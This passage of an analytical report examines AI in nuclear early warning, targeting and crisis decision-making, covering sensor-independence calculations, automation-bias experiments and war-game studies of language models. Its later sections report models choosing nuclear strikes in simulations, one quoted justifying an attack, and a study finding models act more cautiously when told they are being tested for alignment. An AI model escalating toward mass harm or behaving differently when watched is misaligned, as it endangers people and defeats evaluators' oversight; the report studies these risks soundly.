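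A second sensor can make an alarm much more likely to be real if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose that it confirms every real attack the first sensor detects, but only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. An alarm from both is then about 91 per cent likely to be real. If the two sensors share software that causes the second to confirm 10 per cent of the first's false alarms, that likelihood drops to about 9 per cent.

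| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.0001 | 91% |
| Two sensors with shared software | 0.01 | 9% |
| Two sensors with shared software that makes the first sensor's false alarms ten times rarer | 0.001 | 50% |

The last row matters most for AI. A system that merges the two channels might reject harmless events far better than the old software and still leave the country worse off, because it creates a way for both channels to fail at once. With these numbers, the first sensor's false alarms would have to become about 100 times rarer to make up for the lost independence.

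The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that in a severe crisis, leaders put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1 per cent. The single sensor is no more accurate than before, but if their estimate is right, its alarm is now 84 per cent likely to be real. If they have misjudged the other side, they will believe a false alarm for reasons that seem rational. An AI system that used political tension as an input could make the same mistake, and would be most likely to make it in a crisis, when its advice mattered most.

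### Training for an attack nobody has recorded

Warning software has to recognise missile launches and judge whether they amount to a nuclear attack. Engineers have recordings for the first task but none for the second. Countries test missiles and launch space rockets, which lets engineers record the heat that the engines give off. In 1980, the US satellite system was already comparing each detection with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles.

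The shortage of data affects testing as much as training. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system mistakes fewer than one in 100,000 harmless events for an attack, engineers would need to test it on about 300,000 such events without an error. At 10,000 events a year, that would take 30 years. To show with the same confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 attacks without a miss. They can only simulate these attacks, so the result depends on their assumptions about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where, and what else would be happening.

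A model trained on simulated attacks learns what simulated attacks look like. If test data leaked into its input, as happened with the live warning system in 1979, the data might match the model's training better than a real attack would, and the model could be more confident in a false alarm than in a real one. Engineers could reduce this risk by marking test data so that the live system always rejects it, which is another safeguard that doesn't require AI.

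Recordings of older missiles are less useful for detecting new ones. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* explains that hypersonic weapons increase the demand for AI in early warning. Yet the newest weapons have the fewest recorded flights. Predicting where a missile will land is also difficult. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and the range of possible impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States. That range stays wide for longer if a missile can manoeuvre.

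An adversary can exploit what a model has learned. It could hold regular exercises that resemble the opening of an attack, so that a model trained on them learns to score the pattern as harmless. Or it could imitate launches with decoys to find out which ones produce a reaction. A rule-based system has similar weaknesses, but its engineers can read the rules and work out what would get past them.

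Automated warning has been used in combat for air defence. In 2003, the US Patriot system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop, as Chatham House notes. The Patriot has a different job from nuclear early warning, with only seconds to decide and much less serious consequences for a mistake. But the shootdowns show that years of peacetime testing and a human operator don't guarantee correct identification in war.

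### The case for AI in warning

In the 1950s the United States began building SAGE, a network of 24 command centres whose computers combined reports from many radars to find Soviet bombers. It cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project, according to Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019). Today, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines raw satellite and radar feeds and characterises possible threats, according to Saltini and colleagues. They expect AI to help it combine the feeds faster and produce fewer false positives.

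In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to Agahi. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon was seeking a tool to identify missile threats. It would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project has published results showing how well its software would perform in a nuclear crisis.

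The most concrete argument for such tools is that they could save time. By Brown's account, officers took almost six minutes to resolve the 1979 alarm. If a missile arrives in 15 minutes and the president takes ten to decide, officers have only five. If software could find the contradiction between the display and the sensors in ten seconds, they could spend the remaining minutes calling the radar sites.

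Better discrimination would also help. In the illustrative calculation, making a single sensor's false alarms ten times rarer raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Officers would also be spared some of the thousands of routine conferences, which might leave them more alert for the few that matter. Software could also monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a fault. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past false alarms. A program that continuously compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the direct feeds would probably have caught the bad chip in 1980 before any bomber crews started their engines.

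Sankaran expects AI to speed up an already highly automated warning system only slightly. He would prefer an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alert is false and presents it to leaders who are under great pressure to believe the alert. Petrov had to do this alone, with what he called "a funny feeling in my gut". Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alarms.

There are too few serious false alarms to train a model, but the thousands of minor ones would be useful. The difficulty is how officers would use the output. If the algorithm produced an innocent explanation for every alarm, they would learn to ignore it. It would sometimes have to report that it had found no good explanation, and officers might then take that as confirmation of an attack. An enemy planning an attack would also try to supply it with innocent explanations. The risk that the algorithm would lead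 officers to dismiss a true warning is easier to accept in a country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate.

The case for using AI is strongest for narrow tasks whose answers engineers can check, such as whether a sensor is faulty or whether a single track is a missile. It is much weaker for judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

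### Whether AI could count as a confirming source

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, is the main protection against acting on a single error. Published descriptions of it do not fully settle whether an AI assessment could be one of the two sources. Hart and Goldwater described two sources that each detect a different physical phenomenon. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* refers more loosely to two different "information sources" that must confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates.

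An AI model doesn't qualify under the physical definition because it has no sensor of its own. A model that re-examines the satellite data may usefully catch a mistake in the first analysis, but if sunlight has flooded the sensor, both analyses start from the same bad measurement. The paired AI systems that Depp and Scharre suggest would have the same weakness if both relied on that sensor.

The looser definition might admit an AI system that reads other intelligence, such as intercepted radio traffic or images of missile bases. Its errors would be more independent of the satellite's, but they would depend on the political situation. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer, was a cover for an invasion. A model trained to find signs of Western attack plans could well have found some that September and "confirmed" the five missiles. If such a source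 wrongly confirmed one false alarm in five during a tense period, instead of one in 1,000, a confirmed alarm in the illustrative calculation would be only about 5 per cent likely to be real.

AI can weaken the rule even if nobody counts it as a source. If one model merges the satellite and radar data before officers see either, the two sensors give them only one picture, and the shared-software row of the table applies. The officers of 1979 and 1980 avoided that problem because some of the data reached them by separate routes. In 1985, GAO criticised NORAD and other command posts because their computers did not process data identically. Identical processing would help commanders agree in a crisis, but in June 1980 the disagreement between their screens helped them find the fault. A modernised system could give every command post the same merged picture for speed and still keep a direct feed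 from each type of sensor, with people trained to read it.

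## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A direct sensor feed protects against a false warning only if officers believe it over the AI. Many analysts accept AI that only provides information because they assume a person will check it, and experiments have tested how well people do so. Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong advice, which in a warning centre could turn a false alarm into a reported attack. Algorithm aversion can lead them to reject correct advice because it comes from a machine, so officers might ignore software that had recognised a sunlit cloud.

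### An aircraft identification test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

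In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and also varied whether the survey described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with some background know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

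The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and about half of the advice was right. Few participants were experts, too. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose top scores were near 0.9, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The best performers followed an AI more often when the survey described it as extensively tested (20 per cent) than when it described it as still in testing (16 per cent). In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Certifying an AI tool for nuclear use could similarly make officers more willing to believe it when it is wrong.

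### Tests on military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores and AI background, but people weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the study can't show that military training caused the difference.

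The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting right advice. Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice as algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of right advice, and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures are probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. But their total of 516 cadet rounds nearly matches the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, which is about 519 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent). If the total includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, cadets who kept a right answer were counted as rejecting right advice. In that case, the 8.3 per cent would also understate how often wrong advice overturns a right answer.

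Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as accepting it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli forces, found more distrust of AI than deference to it. Researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. The gap was widest when a strike would cause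 heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This result challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that people can tell good AI advice from bad. Someone who approves fewer of an AI's recommendations may be rejecting its mistakes, its correct answers or both. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

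Advice may have little effect when people can see the answer for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Labels imitating an AI's object recognition made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and a study of 81 people could have missed a moderate effect. The finding also may not apply to a warning officer, who cannot directly see a missile on the other side of the world.

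*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Officers trusted the AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and operated under some human control and international oversight. The survey measured what officers say about AI, which may differ from how they use it. Their preferences are sensible, but they could weaken oversight if each officer trusts the AI because someone else is supposed to be checking it.

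### Professionals who followed wrong advice

A trial described in NEJM Clinician gives some idea of how trained people respond to plausible mistakes in AI advice. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Half the physicians were offered error-free suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second about 14 points lower, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but its age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors into its advice.

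Experience in a job seems to protect people only partly against wrong machine advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring, sometimes with a wrong label from an AI. When they saw only the wrong label, tutors gave wrong answers 66 per cent of the time and lay people 75.5 per cent. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who received no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

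These rates show how optimistic it would be to assume, without testing, that operators will miss only one false report in 100, although the rates can't be used directly in an event tree for nuclear launch.

A tool can also improve average performance while making people worse at catching its mistakes. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $G$ the gain in people's accuracy in those cases, and $L$ the loss in the cases where it is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is

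$$\Delta = aG - (1-a)L.$$

Suppose that an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, and that its advice raises people's accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 50 points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy rises by 9.4 points, but this average hides the large drop in the 1 per cent of cases where the AI is wrong. The overall gain would be excellent in a maintenance depot, but in warning assessment those cases could include the false alarm that matters most.

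Better AI may make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system give the right answer 5,000 times has good reason to trust it and little practice overruling it.

### Time pressure and high stakes

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect of time pressure on 28 people doing a pathology task. It used a version of a standard measure called weight of advice:

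$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}.$$

A score of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer completely. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. If someone first estimated 20 per cent and the AI said 40, time pressure would raise their final answer from 29.6 to 30.8 per cent. The shift is real but small, and participants were under far less pressure than a reported missile attack would create.

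Other studies suggest that more time does not always help people check advice better. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Extra time probably helps officers most when they can use it to get new information, such as by phoning a radar crew.

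The evidence is also mixed on whether higher stakes make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, but the Israeli personnel became warier of AI as the expected collateral damage increased. No laboratory can reproduce the stakes of nuclear war, so neither result settles how a commander would behave.

The participants in these experiments were cadets, soldiers, doctors, tutors and members of the public, not nuclear commanders. Warning officers have specialised training, work in teams and follow fixed procedures, all of which could help them catch errors. But about half the suggestions in the aircraft test were wrong, so participants, who received bad advice every few minutes, had more reason to stay suspicious than officers using a warning system that might go years without a serious error.

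More realistic tests are possible. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried a prototype simulation of nuclear crisis decisions on a group that included military advisers, giving them uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Serving warning crews could take part in a similar simulation on their own equipment.

### What the screen shows

An officer's response may depend on the wording of the software's output. Wolfsthal's two messages about the same missile activity, from the Federation of American Scientists workshop, were a green "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red "missile launch preparation detected". The red message is more urgent, and it also includes a judgment that the activity is preparation for a launch.

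An analyst can check the claim about fuelling against the satellite image, but "launch preparation" adds a guess about intention, since a crew might fuel a missile for an exercise. Someone who reads only the red box may not realise that the software has gone beyond the evidence. Researchers could separate the effects of wording and colour by showing officers the same image with each wording in each colour and comparing their assessments. Workshop participants agreed that psychologists need to study this kind of framing further.

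Adding a confidence score or an explanation to AI advice doesn't reliably help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested raters with different kinds of AI assistance. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its judgement, evidence and reasoning cut their odds of a right answer by about half compared with no assistance. Showing its judgement with a confidence score cut them by about 30 per cent. Showing the judgement alone had no statistically significant effect, but the estimated effects with and without the score may have been almost the same size, so this is weak evidence that hiding the score would help.

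Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy barely changed. The extra detail in the Israeli experiment made people more willing to approve AI-recommended strikes, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

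### Where people can check the AI

People are better able to catch an AI's mistakes if they have time, information that doesn't depend on the AI, feedback on earlier decisions and practice at the task themselves. The table shows estimates of how far six tasks offer these conditions, based on public descriptions of the American system.

| Task | Time | Independent source | Feedback | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
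| Predictive maintenance | Days or weeks | The part itself | Usually, from inspections and failures | Daily work |
| Message routing | Too little for a person to approve each route | Confirmation from the recipient | Almost at once | Daily, but not on a network under attack |
| Intelligence sorting | Often hours | The unsorted images | Only on images that analysts open | Daily work |
| Advance target planning | Months | Older software and other planners | None on the harm a real strike would do | Regular planning work |
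| Warning assessment | Minutes | Sensor feeds that bypass the AI | On harmless events, but not on attacks | Routine detections and simulated attacks |
| Advice to the president in a crisis | Possibly less than 10 minutes | Advisers who haven't relied on the same AI | None from a real nuclear attack | Exercises |

Maintenance appears safest, for much the same reasons that it meets most of Lin's conditions. Intelligence sorting appears nearly as safe, except that analysts don't open the images the software discards, so they never learn what they missed in them. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test this kind of mistake, an error of omission, because their participants always made a first identification before receiving any advice. The experiments on following bad suggestions therefore provide little evidence about one of the main risks in a task that many experts consider fairly safe.

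Warning officers get plenty of feedback, but almost all of it comes from harmless alerts. They could therefore learn from it to dismiss a real attack, as Hart and Goldwater feared.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool for years may lose the ability to work without it. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried that this loss of skill could lead to panic if the AI failed. Stein argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, using evidence from aviation, medicine and the nuclear field, that experts who use highly accurate systems do fewer independent checks, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the automation fails. Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry called moral deskilling, in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to machines get worse at making them.

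These arguments are plausible, but they are not based on long-term measurements of nuclear crews. In the aircraft experiment, the people who were worst at the task relied on AI advice the most. This suggests that if officers' skills fade with disuse, they could rely on AI more as they become less able to spot errors.

An AI that filtered out harmless detections could speed up this process. Routine conferences would interrupt officers less often, but officers would also get less practice reading the sensors. A command could compensate by having crews regularly assess recorded events without the AI, then testing whether their accuracy holds up over the years.

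### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training helps with some tasks. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated, and training improved their performance. Spotting a fake image is a different skill from overruling advice from a trusted system, though. The doctors' 20 hours of training didn't stop planted errors from lowering their scores. Every doctor in that trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

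Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of doing this in AI-assisted writing and found that most differences in over-reliance between them were not statistically significant. Asking officers to record their own assessment before seeing the AI's output would at least preserve an independent opinion, though it takes time. One study cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that people under time pressure responded faster and about as accurately when they received the AI's advice before making a first decision.

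Designers can also change what the AI contributes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. Another design split each question into smaller tasks and hid the AI's answers. This reduced the signs of over-reliance but also removed useful help, and people scored 25.1 points lower than with the two-answer display on questions the AI had got right.

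That drawback could be worth accepting in warning assessment. Software that only flagged a disagreement between a radar feed and the main display would give officers a specific discrepancy to investigate, without giving them a machine's conclusion to defer to.

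## Planning, targeting and crisis advice in simulations

Warning officers judge whether an attack is real, while planners and advisers work out how to respond. AI could help planners and advisers with tasks ranging from planning a missile's route to forecasting the enemy's next move. Some of these tasks have answers that people can check, but others depend on guesses about another government's intentions. Most of the recent evidence on such guesses comes from simulations in which language models play or advise the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

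### Advance planning and real-time targeting

A war plan starts from a database of possible targets. Saltini and colleagues explain that satellite images give the exact positions of fixed targets, such as missile silos, while satellites, drones and ground sensors search for targets that move. New reports go into the same database as the historical records. Traditional planning software then calculates fixed flight paths, and planners work out the logistics of each option ahead of time.

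In peacetime, planners have months to check the result. A second team can repeat the calculations, a lawyer can object to a target, and a new commander can ask why it is on the list.

With adaptive targeting, much of this work would happen during the crisis. Software would rank targets by threat, strategic importance and current position, and might reassign a missile from one target to another. Saltini and colleagues expect that AI could even prepare the technical instructions for firing, with targeting officers reviewing each change before anyone acts on it. After a strike, the software would use images of the damage to update the ranking. The researchers infer much of this from official hints and open literature, because the real systems are secret.

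The officers' review would be much weaker than in peacetime. Suppose a satellite spots a missile launcher on a truck, and a warhead needs 30 minutes to get there. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that spot by then, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The software has to predict where the truck will be, and the officer has to approve an aim point based on a prediction that nobody can check in time.

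Each change also affects the rest of the plan. A missile reassigned to the truck no longer covers its old target, so the software may move a second missile to fill the gap, and then a third. Planners can study the whole revised plan in peacetime, but in a crisis an officer may see only a list with a few new lines at the top.

### Calculations and guesses

Assigning weapons to targets is a calculation once planners have decided how much each target matters. If the weapons are identical and succeed or fail independently, the expected value of a plan is

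$$V = \sum_j v_j\left[1-(1-DE)^{x_j}\right],$$

where $v_j$ is the value that planners give target $j$, $x_j$ is the number of weapons aimed at it, and $DE$ is the damage expectancy of a single weapon.

Suppose there are three weapons, each with the damage expectancy of 0.69 from the earlier example, and two targets, worth 10 points and 4 points. Aiming two weapons at the more valuable target and one at the other gives an expected 11.8 points. The opposite split gives 10.5, and aiming all three at the more valuable target gives 9.7. Real planning involves far more combinations, as well as limits on range and timing, but plans can be scored the same way. Engineers can compare an AI's plan with one from older software and keep the one that scores higher.

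The score's usefulness depends on how well planners value each target. Suppose the 10-point target is the command post from which the enemy's leader could order a ceasefire. Destroying it might do a lot of military damage but also make the war impossible to stop. If planners therefore cut its value to 3 points, the best plan aims two weapons at the other target.

Whether 10 or 3 is right depends on what the leader intends, who would take over and whether local commanders would fire without orders. No test can answer these questions, so this part of planning fails Lin's ground-truth condition. If an AI estimated the values itself and then calculated the best plan, the calculation would be sound, but the precise-looking number it produced would depend on a guess.

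### When accurate targeting is the danger

Like the new warning satellites that worried Hruby and Miller, software that locates an adversary's nuclear forces could make war more likely even if it never made a mistake.

Countries put missiles on trucks and submarines so that some would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. If a country has $N$ launchers, an attacker can track a share $t$ of them at once and destroys a share $k$ of those it tracks, the expected number of survivors is

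$$S = N(1-tk).$$

Suppose there are 100 launchers and the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the ones it tracks. If it can track 20 per cent of them, 82 survive. If AI lets it track 95 per cent, only 14 or 15 survive, and missile defences might stop some of the missiles they fire.

Small submarine fleets are even more exposed. Suppose a country keeps two submarines at sea, and an adversary's chance of tracking each one rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. If the chances are independent and the attacker destroys whatever it tracks, the risk of losing both in a surprise attack rises from 0.25 per cent to 25 per cent. If the AI has learned to recognise a feature both submarines share, such as the sound of a pump, the risk could approach 50 per cent.

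The US Navy's Undersea Constellation is a concept for a network of underwater sensors, uncrewed vehicles and communication links. Saltini and colleagues mention it as a possible source of targeting data. It does not show that anyone can track missile submarines reliably. That ability would be among a navy's most closely guarded secrets.

The secrecy makes the problem worse because a government that fears for its missiles can't measure how well its rival tracks them. It must guess from budgets, exercises and boasts, and a cautious planner will assume the worst. Besides the posture changes already described, the government might let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. In a crisis, it might fire first because it expects to lose the missiles anyway.

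A government can have a defensible reason to want this ability, since a missile destroyed on the ground can't hit its cities. But 14 surviving missiles could still kill millions of people, so the attacker would need near-perfect tracking to be safe. Its rival would start to worry long before the tracking got that good.

The usual safeguards don't help with this risk. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't reassure the rival, who fears what the human will decide. More testing may increase that fear, because it makes the software more accurate. The software may also belong entirely to conventional forces. An image filter that picks out missile trucks looks fairly safe as a tool for sorting intelligence, but the country that owns the trucks sees it as part of a possible first strike.

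### Early crisis games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of language models as national leaders. In each game, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination, and didn't tell the models that they were in a simulation.

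In the simulations, GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, and its output justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, which for GPT-3.5 still meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game in the neutral situation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

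All these models are now obsolete, but the game is still useful for testing what changes a model's behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the neutral situation with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing ten games under each set of conditions, and scored each nation's actions for escalation. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut it by up to 48 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

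The request to think about de-escalation also reduced nuclear actions to zero, but the ten games without it had only about six in total. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence comes from a single weak model, and they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions reduced escalation this much, so a careless or hostile user could probably increase it just as easily.

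### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They could announce one action and take another. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Payne also built in accidents by giving nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen.

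King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. It also quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use, a separate result, occurred in 95 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice.

The figure for tactical use may be too high. Payne gave each option a hidden score and set the threshold for tactical use at 450, but threatening to destroy the enemy's cities scores 850 without involving an explosion. Claude once chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". If Payne counted every action above 450, some of the games counted as tactical use may have included a threat but no nuclear strike.

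GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game and crossed the 450 threshold in 17 per cent of them. With one, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning only a third of those games compared with all of its games without one, because it kept underestimating what a cornered opponent would do.

Much of this is sensible play under the rules. A side that is behind on the last turn can win only by being more aggressive than its opponent, and the game ends before it faces any later consequences. The instructions also encouraged aggression. Players in one scenario were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the different stories in those games.

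No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The rules also help to explain this, since a side that made a concession while its opponent held firm would lose territory. Threats worked badly too, with opponents backing down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. The study covered three models and 21 games, so its percentages describe those models and shouldn't be read as estimates for AI in general.

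### Larger tests with simpler choices

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models questions instead of running a back-and-forth game, so that they could collect much more data. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, then asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

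In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended one.

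The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. On average, models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. When they added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It didn't change significantly for the other five models.

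Asking the same question again could also change the answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much starker choice. They advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the instructions included nothing about civilians. Touchent ran each model 30 times in every combination of three situations and four languages.

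GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched at least 83 per cent of the time in every situation and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often, and its rate varied with the language. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

Touchent then gave Claude the English version with an extra instruction about which language to reason in. Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, compared with 40 per cent originally. The instruction to reason in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, although it had nothing to do with the strategic situation.

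GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games, by Payne's threshold |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games, by Payne's threshold |
| Touchent | Advise on one last move with no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
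| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game and only one in a single question. Even so, calling GPT-5.2 warlike or restrained would make little sense without describing the task.

A model may also behave differently when its input indicates that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios didn't involve nuclear weapons. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3. With this sentence added, the chance of winning also had less influence on the answers. Few real tests would include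 such an explicit statement, but a military that tests a model's caution before buying it may still overestimate how cautious the model will be in use.

### What the games show about advice to leaders

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. Military war games exist to study human judgement, including how players argue with their colleagues and which intelligence they ignore, and a model's score in a game can't replace that study.

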